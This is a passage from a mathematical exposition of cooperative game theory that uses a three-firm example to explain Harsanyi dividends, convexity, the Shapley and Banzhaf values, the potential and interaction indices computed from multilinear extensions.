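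A dividend of 0 can have several causes. If a player never adds anything to any coalition, then all the dividends of groups containing that player are 0, and Dehez notes that the converse holds too. The haulier does add something, since a(AC) = 6, but only when the dairy is present. Dehez calls a player i necessary for a player j if j adds nothing to any coalition without i. He reports a lemma by van den Brink and colleagues that every group containing j but not i then has a dividend of 0. The dairy is necessary for the haulier, so a(C) and a(BC) are both 0.

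In Shapley's example of the landlord and the peasants, the peasants produce nothing without the landlord, so only groups that include the landlord can have nonzero dividends. Suppose that the land yields nothing without peasants, and that one, two and three peasants raise crops worth 10, 18 and 24. Successive peasants then add 10, 8 and 6. The landlord and one peasant have a dividend of 10, the landlord and two peasants have 18 − 2 × 10 = −2, and the landlord and three peasants have 24 − 3 × 10 − 3 × (−2) = 0. These are the first, second and third differences of the crop's value, starting from no peasants, and the second is negative because returns diminish.

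The dividends in the three-firm game also determine how much any two firms help each other in the presence of the third. The discrete derivative for the dairy and the bakery was 6 without the haulier and 3 with it. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens call this derivative the marginal interaction between two players in the presence of a coalition T in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. For each pair of firms, it equals the pair's dividend when the third firm is absent, and that dividend plus a(ABC) when the third firm is present.

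| Pair | Interaction without the third firm | Interaction with the third firm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 3 |
| B and C | 0 | −3 |

The two columns differ by the same −3 in every row. This is as much the dairy's effect on the other two firms as the haulier's effect on the dairy and the bakery, so the dividend is not a reason to blame any one firm for the overlap. The bakery and the haulier do not affect each other until the dairy joins, and then they compete for its cheese.

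### Signs and convexity

A game is convex if

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for all coalitions S and T. Shapley proved in 1971 that this is the same as requiring that no player's marginal contribution ever falls when the coalition it joins gets larger. Convexity matters for dividing the proceeds because, as he also showed, every order of arrival in a convex game gives a division in the core. The three-firm game is not convex, since the haulier adds 6 to the dairy but only 3 to the dairy and the bakery. And in the order A, B, C the bakery receives 10, although no core division can give it more than 7.

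A game is convex if every group of two or more players has a non-negative dividend. Player i's marginal contribution to T is a(i) plus the dividends of all groups made up of i and at least one member of T. Enlarging T adds dividends to this sum and removes none, so the contribution cannot fall if the added dividends are non-negative. If the single players' dividends are also non-negative, the game is positive, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses the term. In a positive game, adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. Dehez mentions models of river sharing, queueing and legal liability as examples.

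A convex game can nevertheless have negative dividends. Suppose several firms each need a licence that costs 1 million euros, and a coalition can share a single licence. A coalition of k firms then saves k − 1 million. The first firm to join adds nothing and each later one adds 1 million, so a firm's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows, and the game is convex. But three firms save only 2 million together, while each of the three pairs among them has a dividend of 1 million, so the dividend of the three firms is 2 − 3 × 1 = −1 million. For four firms the dividend is 3 − 6 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 1 million, and the signs continue to alternate for larger groups.

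So one negative dividend doesn't prove that cooperation has diminishing returns. A game is convex exactly when every pair's marginal interaction, which is a sum of dividends, is at least 0 whichever other players are present. With three licence-sharing firms, a pair's interaction is 1 when the third firm is absent and 1 − 1 = 0 when it is present, so the game is convex. In the three-firm game with the bakery and the haulier, that pair has an interaction of −3, so the game is not convex.

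A negative dividend does not necessarily make the core empty, either. For three players, Dehez compares the pairs with the grand coalition after subtracting what each player earns alone. In our game this leaves 6, 6 and 0 for the pairs, 12 in all, and 9 for the three firms together. The dividend of ABC is negative when the pairs' total exceeds 9, but the core is non-empty as long as that total is at most twice 9, or 18. Our total of 12 meets both conditions.

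### Large dividends and k-additive games

The size of a dividend is no guide to how much of the total a group produces. Take a committee of ten in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least six members and 0 otherwise. Each group of six has a dividend of 1, but there are 210 such groups, and the dividends of larger groups have to cancel the excess:

| Group size | Number of groups | Dividend of each | Total |
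|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 1 | 210 |
| 7 | 120 | −6 | −720 |
| 8 | 45 | 21 | 945 |
| 9 | 10 | −56 | −560 |
| 10 | 1 | 126 | 126 |

The totals add up to 1. The decision is worth only 1, so the full committee's dividend of 126 can't sensibly be read as its contribution, nor the total of −720 for groups of seven as value they destroy. The dividends are correct as coordinates, but describing this game by the number of votes is far more informative.

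Some games are k-additive, meaning that every coalition with more than k members has a dividend of 0. In a 1-additive game, each coalition earns the sum of what its members earn alone. In a 2-additive game, pairs can also interact, but a pair's interaction is the same whoever else is present. A 2-additive game with ten players has at most 10 + 45 = 55 nonzero dividends, whereas an arbitrary ten-player game can have 1,023. The landlord's game is 3-additive, and it would still be 3-additive with a fourth peasant who added 4.

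Grabisch and colleagues write a game as a polynomial, which makes k-additivity easy to recognise. Let p, q and r be 1 if the dairy, the bakery and the haulier are present, and 0 if they are absent. The three-firm game is then

6p + 4q + 6pq + 6pr − 3pqr.

The dividends are the coefficients, and a k-additive game is one whose polynomial has degree k or less. This game has degree 3.

Deleting the last term would make the game 2-additive and change only the worth of ABC, from 19 to 22. A different 2-additive game gives the smallest sum of squared errors over all eight coalitions. If the empty coalition may have a worth other than 0, this best approximation is off by 0.375 at each coalition, and its coefficient of pq is 4.5 instead of 6. The coefficient changes because the unanimity games are not orthogonal, a drawback that Grabisch points out. In an orthogonal basis, we could drop a coordinate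 without adjusting the others.

### Dividends as weights of evidence

Non-negative dividends also appear in Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertain evidence without requiring a probability for each individual possibility. Possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true, take the place of players. A mass m(S) is the weight of the evidence that supports the set S without favouring any smaller set within it. The masses are non-negative and add up to 1, and the empty set has mass 0. The belief in S is the total mass of S and its subsets, so belief is a running total and, as Grabisch and colleagues note, the masses are its Möbius transform.

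Suppose an inspector wants to know which of the three firms spoiled a delivery. Evidence with a mass of 0.5 points to the dairy, 0.3 points to either the dairy or the bakery, and the remaining 0.2 doesn't distinguish between the three firms. The belief that the culprit is the dairy or the bakery is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The belief that it is the bakery is 0, because no evidence singles it out. The plausibility that it is the bakery is 1 minus the belief that it is one of the other two firms, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all the mass were on single firms, belief and plausibility would be equal and form an ordinary probability.

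A belief function is thus a positive game in which the grand coalition is worth 1. Dividing the worths of the three-firm game by 19 makes the grand coalition worth 1, but the result is not a belief function because ABC has a mass of −3/19. Masses and dividends also differ in meaning, although they share the same mathematics. A mass on AB reflects an inability to tell the dairy from the bakery, while a dividend at AB is something the two produce together.

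### The empty coalition as a starting point

The dividend of S is the discrete derivative at the empty coalition ∅, so it measures how the members of S interact when nobody else is there. This is a serious objection to reading it as "the" synergy of the group, because we could just as well start from the grand coalition. Grabisch and colleagues define a co-Möbius transform b(S), which measures the interaction among the members of S when all other players are present. It equals the sum of the dividends of S and of every group that contains S. Dempster–Shafer theory calls it the commonality function.

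| Group | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend a, nobody else present | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Co-Möbius b, everybody else present | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

Either row is enough to reconstruct the game. For example, the dairy's worth alone is the full coalition's worth of 19, minus 7 for the bakery's departure and 3 for the haulier's, plus their interaction of −3, which makes 6. Only the entry for ABC is the same in both rows, because there are no players outside ABC to be present or absent.

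A statement such as "the bakery and the haulier do not interact" is therefore incomplete, because it is true of the two on their own but false once the dairy has joined. If the firms are considering which partnerships to form from scratch, the dividends are the relevant figures. If all three already work together and the bakery and the haulier are each thinking of leaving, the relevant figure is −3. The bakery leaving alone would reduce the total by 7, and the haulier leaving alone would reduce it by 3, but both leaving would reduce it by 19 − 6 = 13, which is 3 more than the sum of the separate losses.

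Starting from the empty coalition has one practical advantage. The dividend of AB depends only on the worths of AB, A and B, so it stays at 6 however many other firms enter the market. The co-Möbius value of AB may change with every new entrant, because "everybody else" is then a different group. A measure that considers the other coalitions a group might join, and not just the empty coalition or everybody else, has to average the interaction over many coalitions, so it depends on the weights used.

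## How does the Shapley value follow from the dividends?

The dividends of the three firms add up to 19, so the firms can share out the 19 by splitting each dividend among the members of its group. Harsanyi found that the Shapley value splits every dividend equally. Shapley defined the value in 1953 by a short list of requirements, and the equal split follows from them in a few lines.

### Shapley's axioms

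A value is a rule φ that assigns a payoff φ_i(v) to every player i in every game v. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the four standard axioms that single out the Shapley value:

- efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition;
- symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same payoff;
- null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0;
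- additivity: a player's payoff in the game v + w is the sum of that player's payoffs in v and in w.

Shapley's original list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covers null players. This axiom requires the members of a group T to share exactly v(T) whenever v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S. If i is a null player, the condition holds both for the set of all players and for the set of all players except i. These two sets have the same worth, so i receives zero.

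To derive the payoffs, write the game as a sum of unanimity games, v = Σ a(S)u_S. By additivity, we can divide each term on its own and add up the results. In the game a(S)u_S, players outside S never change a coalition's worth, so they get 0. Any two members of S are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks both is still worth nothing after one of them joins. By symmetry, all members of S therefore get the same amount, and by efficiency these amounts add up to a(S). Each member gets a(S)/|S|, and so

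Sh_i(v) = Σ a(S)/|S|, over all coalitions S that contain i.

This proves that no other rule can satisfy the axioms, but we still have to check that this one does. The rule distributes every dividend in full, and the dividends add up to v(N), so it is efficient. Replacing a player in a group with an interchangeable one doesn't change the group's dividend, so interchangeable players receive equal amounts. Every group containing a null player has a dividend of 0, so a null player receives nothing. Möbius inversion only adds and subtracts worths, so the dividends of v + w are the sums of the dividends of v and w, and the players' payoffs add in the same way.

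For the three firms, leaving out the zero dividend of BC, the formula gives:

| Firm | Own dividend | Share of AB | Share of AC | Share of ABC | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 3 | – | −1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | – | 3 | −1 | 2 |

It might seem odd that a claim about three particular firms should depend on how a rule treats every conceivable game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it doesn't have to. It is enough to apply the axioms to the games we can build by adding and subtracting subgames of v. Möbius inversion explains why this is enough. Let v_S be the game in which only members of S count, so that v_S(T) = v(S ∩ T). Then v_S is the sum of a(T)u_T over all T ⊆ S, which is a running total whose amounts are games instead of numbers. Inverting it gives

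a(S)u_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_T, over all T ⊆ S.

So every game that the proof uses is a sum or difference of subgames of v.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value is also a player's marginal contribution averaged over all orders of arrival. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, connect the two definitions by considering which member of a coalition arrives last. In the unanimity game u_S, the worth of the players who have arrived rises from 0 to 1 when the last member of S arrives, and no other arrival changes it. If all orders are equally likely, each member of S is the last of them to arrive with probability 1/|S|. The average marginal contribution in u_S is therefore 1/|S| for members and 0 for everyone else, just as in the dividend formula. Both calculations are linear in the worths, so because they agree on the unanimity games, they agree on every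 game.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 6 | 2 |

The first two orders give divisions outside the core, but the average lies inside it.

Several orders can lead to the same marginal contribution, so we can also average over coalitions. A coalition T of t players arrives before player i, and everyone else after, in t!(n − t − 1)! of the n! orders. For the dairy, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other firms alone and 1/3 for joining both, so its average marginal contribution is 6/3 + 12/6 + 12/6 + 15/3 = 11.

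### The potential

Paying each firm its marginal contribution to the other two fails because 15 + 7 + 3 = 25. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, keep the idea but measure the contributions on a different scale. They look for a function P with P(∅) = 0 whose marginal contributions are efficient in every coalition:

Σ [P(S) − P(S∖{i})] = v(S), where the sum runs over all i in S.

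Rearranging gives a recursion, which Hart uses to prove that there is exactly one such function:

P(S) = [v(S) + Σ P(S∖{i})] / |S|.

For example, P(AB) = (16 + 4 + 6)/2 = 13. The dividends give the same function without recursion. Divide each dividend by the size of its group, and take the running total:

P(S) = Σ a(T)/|T|, over all T ⊆ S.

| Coalition S | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
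| Dividend divided by size | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Potential P(S) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 15 |

Removing i from S removes exactly the terms whose groups contain i. When we add up the losses over all members of S, each a(T)/|T| appears |T| times, so it contributes a(T) in total. The dividends within S add up to v(S), so this P has the required property. For the grand coalition, the loss from removing i is the dividend formula for Sh_i. The dairy gets P(ABC) − P(BC) = 15 − 4 = 11, the bakery gets 15 − 9 = 6 and the haulier gets 15 − 13 = 2.

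This use of discrete differentiation is separate from the one that produces the dividends. We get the dividend of ABC by taking differences of v in all three directions, starting at the empty coalition, whereas the dairy's Shapley value is a single difference of P, in the dairy's direction, at the grand coalition. To get from the dividends to P, we divide each dividend by the size of its group and sum the results. Without the division, P would equal v, and the final differences would be 15, 7 and 3 again.

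The game's polynomial is 6p + 4q + 6pq + 6pr − 3pqr. Dividing each coefficient by the number of variables in its term gives the potential, 6p + 4q + 3pq + 3pr − pqr. The derivative of the potential with respect to p is 6 + 3q + 3r − qr, which gives a payoff of 11 when the bakery and the haulier are present (q = r = 1). A term with three variables contributes equally to three payoffs, so adding up the payoffs reverses the division by 3.

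*Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value* describes two other meanings of the potential that don't involve dividends. Hart and Mas-Colell compute it as an expected normalised worth, by choosing a coalition size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With three firms, the average worth per member is 10/3 for single firms, 16/3 for pairs and 19/3 for all three. The mean of these figures is 5, and multiplying by the number of firms gives a potential of 15. André Casajus showed in 2014 that the potential is also the expected total worth when all the players split into groups at random. For three firms, the grand coalition forms with probability 1/3 and each of the other four partitions with probability 1/6. Those four are worth 16, 16, 10 and 10, so the expected total worth is 19/3 + 52/6 = 15.

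Stern and Tettenhorst instead assign differences to the edges of the cube, using the dairy's marginal contributions on the four edges where the dairy joins and 0 on the other eight. No game has exactly these differences, because if the other firms never added anything, the dairy's four contributions would all be equal, and they vary. Stern and Tettenhorst therefore take the game whose differences are closest by least squares, and its worth at ABC is the dairy's Shapley value of 11. The games constructed this way for the three firms add up to v, but their worths at smaller coalitions are harder to interpret. For example, the dairy's game is worth 8.75 at A, although the dairy earns 6 alone.

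### Sharing the dividends unequally

Shapley also considered unequal shares in his doctoral thesis of 1953. In a weighted Shapley value, each player i has a positive weight λ_i, and the members of each group divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. If the dairy has a weight of 2 and the other firms have 1 each, the dairy gets two thirds of a(AB) and a(AC) and half of a(ABC). Its payoff is 6 + 4 + 4 − 1.5 = 12.5, while the bakery gets 5.25 and the haulier gets 1.25.

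Kalai and Samet show that weighted values are also averages over orders of arrival, but with unequal probabilities. They build each order from the end, drawing the last player with probability proportional to weight, then the second-to-last in the same way from those who remain, and so on. The probability that a member of S arrives after the rest of S is then its share of the group's total weight. They also allow weights of 0. A player with weight 0 gets nothing from a group that includes someone with positive weight, and a further ranking determines how players with weight 0 share among themselves.

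To characterise these values, Kalai and Samet replace symmetry with an axiom about partners. The members of a group are partners if no proper subset of the group adds worth to any coalition of outsiders. The axiom requires partners to divide their joint payoff as they would if it were the prize in a unanimity game among themselves. The weighted values, whatever their weights, are exactly the values that satisfy this axiom, efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom, and the requirement that payoffs be non-negative in games where joining never lowers a coalition's worth.

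In a weighted value, two players' shares of the dividend are in the same ratio in every group they both belong to. The Harsanyi set also includes divisions where this ratio varies from group to group. It consists of every division of v(N) in which the members of each group share its dividend in non-negative proportions that add up to 1. The set is also called the selectope, because it can be built by selecting one member of each group to receive the group's whole dividend, and then taking all weighted averages of the divisions that different selections produce.

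The Harsanyi set always contains the core. The least that a coalition S can receive in the Harsanyi set is the sum of the positive dividends of groups inside S and the negative dividends of all groups with a member in S. This minimum is never more than v(S), which includes the same positive dividends but only the negative dividends of groups inside S. A division belongs to the Harsanyi set if it is efficient and gives every coalition at least this minimum. Every division in the core meets these conditions, because it is efficient and gives each coalition S at least v(S). If no group of two or more players has a negative dividend, the minimum equals v(S), so the two sets coincide and the Shapley value is in the core.

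Il Idrissi and colleagues compare the Harsanyi set with the Weber set, which contains the average marginal contributions for every possible probability distribution over the orders of arrival. Under each distribution, a member's share of the dividend of S is its chance of being the last of S to arrive, so the Weber set lies inside the Harsanyi set. The Weber set also contains the core. In the three-firm game, the dairy can get anything from 9 to 15 in the core, from 6 to 15 in the Weber set and from 3 to 18 in the Harsanyi set. It gets 3 when it gives up both of its gains from cooperation and bears the entire charge of −3. It could earn 6 alone, so belonging to the Harsanyi set does little to recommend a division.

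### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others, weighting each coalition equally. The dairy gets (6 + 12 + 12 + 15)/4 = 11.25, the bakery 6.25 and the haulier 2.25. These add up to 19.75, which is 0.75 more than the firms earn together.

The dividends explain the excess. If each other player is present independently with probability 1/2, the t − 1 other members of a group of t are all present with probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Grabisch and colleagues show that each member's Banzhaf value includes this fraction of the group's dividend. The members of a pair therefore receive the whole dividend between them, while the members of a trio receive 3/4 of it and those of a group of four receive half. The three firms should bear a charge of 3 between them, but under the Banzhaf value they bear only 2.25. In a 2-additive game, where every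 group of more than two players has a dividend of zero, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value.

This lack of efficiency is a defect in a rule for dividing profits, but it matters much less in a measure of how often a player makes a difference. In the committee of ten with a majority of six, a member is decisive when exactly five of the other nine vote in favour, which happens in 126 of 512 cases. Each member's Banzhaf value is therefore about 0.246, which is a meaningful probability even though the ten values add up to almost 2.5. Each member's Shapley value is 0.1. We could scale down the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the total, but the factor would vary from game to game, and the rule would no longer be additive.

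### Are equal shares justified?

Suppose two players can make a profit of 1 together and nothing separately. Swapping the players changes none of the worths, so a rule that uses only the worths must either divide the profit equally or favour one player because of their name. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the uniform distribution over orders of arrival has the maximum entropy, so it assumes the least about the order. Kalai and Samet object that the players may differ in ways the worths leave out. One may have to work harder than the other, represent more people or bargain better.

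When players differ in effort, the worths should account for the cost of that effort before weights are considered. Suppose the shared shops require extra work that costs the dairy 2 million euros, and the worths leave this cost out. The true joint gain is then 4 million instead of 6. The dairy recovers its 2 million and takes half of the remaining 4, so it gets 4 of the original 6 and the bakery gets 2. Weights of 2 and 1 would give the same payments, but here the payments follow from a stated cost and would change with it.

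Having more people behind a player can justify a larger or a smaller share than 11, depending on how those people make decisions. Suppose the dairy has two owners, and we apply the ordinary Shapley value to four individuals instead of three firms. If the dairy can act only when both owners agree, they get 12.5 between them, exactly as with a weight of 2, because the dairy joins when the later owner arrives. If either owner can commit the dairy alone, they get only 9.5, because it joins with the earlier owner, when fewer of the other firms tend to have arrived and it has less to add to. Kalai and Samet prove this connection between size and weights in general.

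A weight meant to raise a player's share can also lower it. Suppose either the dairy or the bakery could provide a service worth 1, and having both provide it adds nothing. The dividends are 1 for each firm and −1 for the pair. With weights of 2 and 1, the dairy bears two thirds of the negative dividend and gets 1/3, while the bakery gets 2/3. For games of this kind, Kalai and Samet propose a second family of weighted values, built from the reversed orders of arrival. They also propose a second axiom, for groups in which any one member is as good as all of them. If we also require positive payoffs for everyone in games that have no null players and where joining never lowers a coalition's worth, then with three or more players only the ordinary Shapley value satisfies both this axiom and the one about partners. This is a strong argument for equal shares because it doesn't assume symmetry.

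Bargaining ability is different because it doesn't change what any coalition can earn. The case for equal shares is better as an argument about fairness than as a forecast of what the firms will agree on. A fair division can reasonably leave bargaining ability out, since being a tough negotiator is not a contribution to the 19 million, but a forecast should take it into account, and the axioms don't determine the weights.

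Additivity deserves at least as much scrutiny as symmetry. It requires us to divide the game −3u_ABC without looking at the other dividends, and in that game the three firms are identical. This rules out a division one might want, in which the bakery and the haulier bear the whole charge of −3, 1.5 each, because they are rivals for the dairy's cheese. The payoffs would then be 12, 5.5 and 1.5. Hart defends the axiom by arguing that if the players will play one of two games with equal probability, it is natural for a payoff assessed in advance to be the average of the payoffs in the two games.

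Peyton Young's 1985 result, which Hart also discusses, makes additivity harder to reject. Young drops additivity and the null player axiom, and instead requires that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. With efficiency and symmetry, this again leaves only the Shapley value. Anyone who wants to charge the bakery and the haulier for their rivalry must therefore let some firm's payoff depend on more than what that firm adds. That is coherent, but it gives up much of the appeal of paying for contributions.

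Hart gives another argument that starts from pairs. The Shapley value is the only rule with two properties. First, it gives any two players what each earns alone plus half of the surplus. Second, it is consistent, meaning that if some players take their payoffs and leave, applying the rule to the rest gives them the same payoffs as before. We can check consistency by paying off the haulier with its Shapley value in each coalition it might join, which is 3 with the dairy alone, 0 with the bakery alone and 2 with both. That leaves 12 − 3 = 9 for the dairy alone, 4 for the bakery alone and 17 for the two together. The surplus is 4, so the dairy gets 9 + 2 = 11 and the bakery gets 4 + 2 = 6. Critics of equal shares can still reject the first property, since it assumes that pairs split their surplus equally.

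Others object to the null player axiom. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* gives the example of a member of society who cannot contribute but may still be entitled to a share. The egalitarian Shapley values, which Reinoud Joosten introduced in 1996, give each player (1 − ε)Sh_i + εv(N)/n, so a null player gets a fraction ε of an equal share. In the three-firm game, ε = 0.3 gives 9.6, 6.1 and 3.3. The dairy and the bakery then get 15.7 together, less than the 16 they can earn without the haulier. The division is outside the core whenever ε exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23.

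*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* also measures how closely other rules follow this line from the Shapley value towards equal division. With four players, movement along the line accounts for about 99.6% of the squared distance between the Shapley value and the solidarity value, which averages marginal contributions within each coalition. It accounts for only about 1% of the squared distance between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf value is not a more egalitarian version of the Shapley value.

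### Games with the same Shapley value

The Shapley value reduces 2ⁿ − 1 worths to n payoffs, so many games must share the same value. Here are three with payoffs of 11, 6 and 2:

| Coalition | The three firms | No interaction | One gain that needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AB | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| AC | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| BC | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| ABC | 19 | 19 | 19 |

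In the middle game, the firms gain nothing by cooperating. In the last one, the only gain from cooperation is a dividend of 6 for ABC, and the haulier adds nothing to either of the other firms alone. The haulier's payoff is 2 in all three games, but if it left, the total would fall by 3 in the original game, by 2 in the middle one and by 6 in the last, so the loss cannot be worked out from the payoff.

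The size of this loss follows from linear algebra. Two games have the same Shapley value exactly when their difference has a Shapley value of 0 for every player. The map from games to payoffs is linear, and it can produce any list of n payoffs, since in a game without interaction each player gets what they earn alone. The games with a value of 0 for every player therefore form a space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1 − n, which is 4 for three players and 1,013 for ten. By the same argument, the Banzhaf value loses the same number of dimensions.

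This space has a basis with one game for each group S of two or more players. The game is the unanimity game u_S minus 1/|S| times the unanimity game of each member. The group's dividend adds 1/|S| to each member's Shapley value, and the member's own dividend of −1/|S| cancels it. There are 2ⁿ − 1 − n such groups, one for each dimension of the space. Grabisch finds a different basis by extending the Shapley value to an invertible transform with an entry for every group. The entries for single players are the Shapley values, and changing the entries for larger groups doesn't affect them.

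The loss comes from calculating the value only for the grand coalition. If we also knew the Shapley values in every subgame, we could recover each worth v(S) by adding up the members' payoffs in the game restricted to S. For instance, without the haulier, the dairy and the bakery would get 9 and 7, which add up to their joint worth of 16.

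## How should the interaction within a group be measured?

The Shapley values of 11, 6 and 2 do not show whether the three firms help or hinder one another, since a game without any interaction can have the same values. The dividends do show this, but a game with ten players has 1,013 of them for groups of two or more. A shorter description would give each pair a single number, called an interaction index. For the dairy and the bakery, the index has to combine two cases, because their interaction is 6 without the haulier and 3 with it. Game theorists have proposed several indices, most of which average the same derivative over different points of the cube.

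### The inside of the cube

Until now, the variables p, q and r have been 1 for a firm that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, let them take every value in between. The resulting function,

g(p, q, r) = 6p + 4q + 6pq + 6pr − 3pqr,

is the multilinear extension of the game. Its values at the corners of the cube are the worths of the eight coalitions, and its coefficients are the dividends.

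The points inside the cube have a concrete meaning. Suppose the dairy, the bakery and the haulier decide independently whether to take part, with probabilities p, q and r. Then g(p, q, r) is the expected worth of the coalition that forms. For n players with probabilities x₁, …, xₙ, the general formula is

g(x) = Σ v(T) · Π xᵢ · Π (1 − xⱼ), over all coalitions T,

where i runs over the members of T and j over the other players. At the centre of the cube every probability is 1/2, so all eight coalitions are equally likely and g is their average worth, 61/8 = 7.625.

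"Multilinear" means that g is linear in each variable while the others stay fixed. Moving p from 0 to 1 therefore changes g at a constant rate, and the discrete derivative in the dairy's direction equals the ordinary partial derivative:

∂g/∂p = 6 + 6q + 6r − 3qr.

At q = 1 and r = 0, ∂g/∂p is 12, the dairy's marginal contribution to the bakery. Differentiating again with respect to q gives the interaction between the dairy and the bakery, ∂²g/∂p∂q = 6 − 3r. This is 6 without the haulier, 3 with it, and between 3 and 6 if the haulier's participation is uncertain.

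Linearity also makes the Taylor series of g exact. Such a series usually needs infinitely many terms, but here differentiating twice with respect to the same variable gives 0, so at most 2ⁿ terms remain. Grabisch and colleagues use this to expand g around any point of the cube. Around the corner where nobody is present, the coefficients are the dividends. Around the centre, the same function is

7.625 + 11.25(p − ½) + 6.25(q − ½) + 2.25(r − ½) + 4.5(p − ½)(q − ½) + 4.5(p − ½)(r − ½) − 1.5(q − ½)(r − ½) − 3(p − ½)(q − ½)(r − ½).

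The coefficient for the dairy and the bakery is now 4.5 instead of 6 because we are measuring from a different point, even though nothing about the firms has changed.

### The Shapley value as an integral

Now let all three probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, so that p = q = r = t. This path is the main diagonal of the cube. Along it the dairy's derivative is 6 + 12t − 3t², and Owen showed that its integral is the dairy's Shapley value:

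∫₀¹ (6 + 12t − 3t²) dt = 6 + 6 − 1 = 11.

For the bakery, the integral of 4 + 6t − 3t² is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and for the haulier the integral of 6t − 3t² is 3 − 1 = 2.

To see why, suppose each firm arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order of arrival is then equally likely. If the dairy arrives at time t, each other firm is already there with probability t, so the dairy's expected marginal contribution is ∂g/∂p at (t, t, t). Averaging this over t gives the dairy's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

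Efficiency now follows from the ordinary fundamental theorem of calculus. On the diagonal, g is a function of one variable, G(t) = 10t + 12t² − 3t³. By the chain rule, its derivative is the sum of the three firms' derivatives, 10 + 24t − 9t². The payoffs therefore add up to

∫₀¹ G′(t) dt = G(1) − G(0) = v(ABC) − v(∅) = 19.

Any other path from the empty coalition to the grand coalition would also divide the full 19 among the firms. Following the edges of the cube in the order A, B, C gives them 6, 10 and 3. The diagonal is the only path that treats all firms alike at every point.

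The dairy's derivative is 6 at the start of the diagonal (its worth alone), 11.25 in the middle (its Banzhaf value) and 15 at the end (its marginal contribution to the other two firms). The derivative at the midpoint always equals the Banzhaf value, and *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) used this result to approximate voting power in the US electoral college. Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials of degree three or less, so it recovers the Shapley value from these three figures: (6 + 4 × 11.25 + 15)/6 = 11. With n players the derivative has degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine the integral. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) computes Shapley values and interactions this way from an approximation of g.

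### Four indices on one diagonal

The same idea works for groups. To get the S-derivative, differentiate g once with respect to each member of S. The term for a group T survives only if T contains all of S, and what remains of it is a(T) times the variables of the members outside S. On the diagonal these variables all equal t, so the S-derivative is

Σ tᵏ a(T), over all T ⊇ S,

where k is the number of members of T outside S. For the dairy and the bakery, this is 6 − 3t. Grabisch and colleagues obtain four measures of interaction from this one formula:

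| Measure | Point on the diagonal | Weight of a(T) | Value for AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | t = 0 | 1 if k = 0, otherwise 0 | 6 |
| Co-Möbius value | t = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | t = 1/2 | 1/2ᵏ | 4.5 |
| Shapley interaction index | average from t = 0 to t = 1 | 1/(k + 1) | 4.5 |

For a single player, the last two are the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index averages the group's discrete derivative over all coalitions of outsiders with equal weight. The Shapley index gives each coalition size equal total weight and divides that weight equally among the coalitions of that size. With only one outsider, both indices give (6 + 3)/2. With two outsiders, they can differ. If four players earn 1 together and smaller groups earn nothing, the derivative for a pair is t², so the Banzhaf index is 1/4 and the Shapley index is 1/3.

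According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Owen defined the Shapley index for pairs, though not under that name, in his paper on multilinear extensions, and Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Murofushi and Soneda were studying decision problems, where two criteria may overlap or reinforce each other. Michel Grabisch then extended the index to larger groups.

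Each of the four lists has an entry for every group and determines the whole game. The dividends can be recovered from the Shapley interactions using the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30, …, one for each value of k. The dairy's dividend, for example, is 11 − ½(4.5 + 4.5) + ⅙(−3) = 6.

The Banzhaf indices are particularly convenient for approximation because they are the coefficients of the expansion around the centre, in which the products are orthogonal. Dropping the last term therefore gives the best 2-additive approximation of the three-firm game. That term is 3/8 or −3/8 at each corner of the cube, which is why the approximation's error is 0.375. Grabisch points out that, up to scaling and sign, these coefficients are also the Fourier transform that computer scientists use for functions on a cube. If the index of each s-player group is divided by 2ˢ and then squared, the results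 add up to the variance of the worths. In the three-firm game, the single firms account for 93.8% of the variance, the pairs for 5.9% and the trio for 0.3%.

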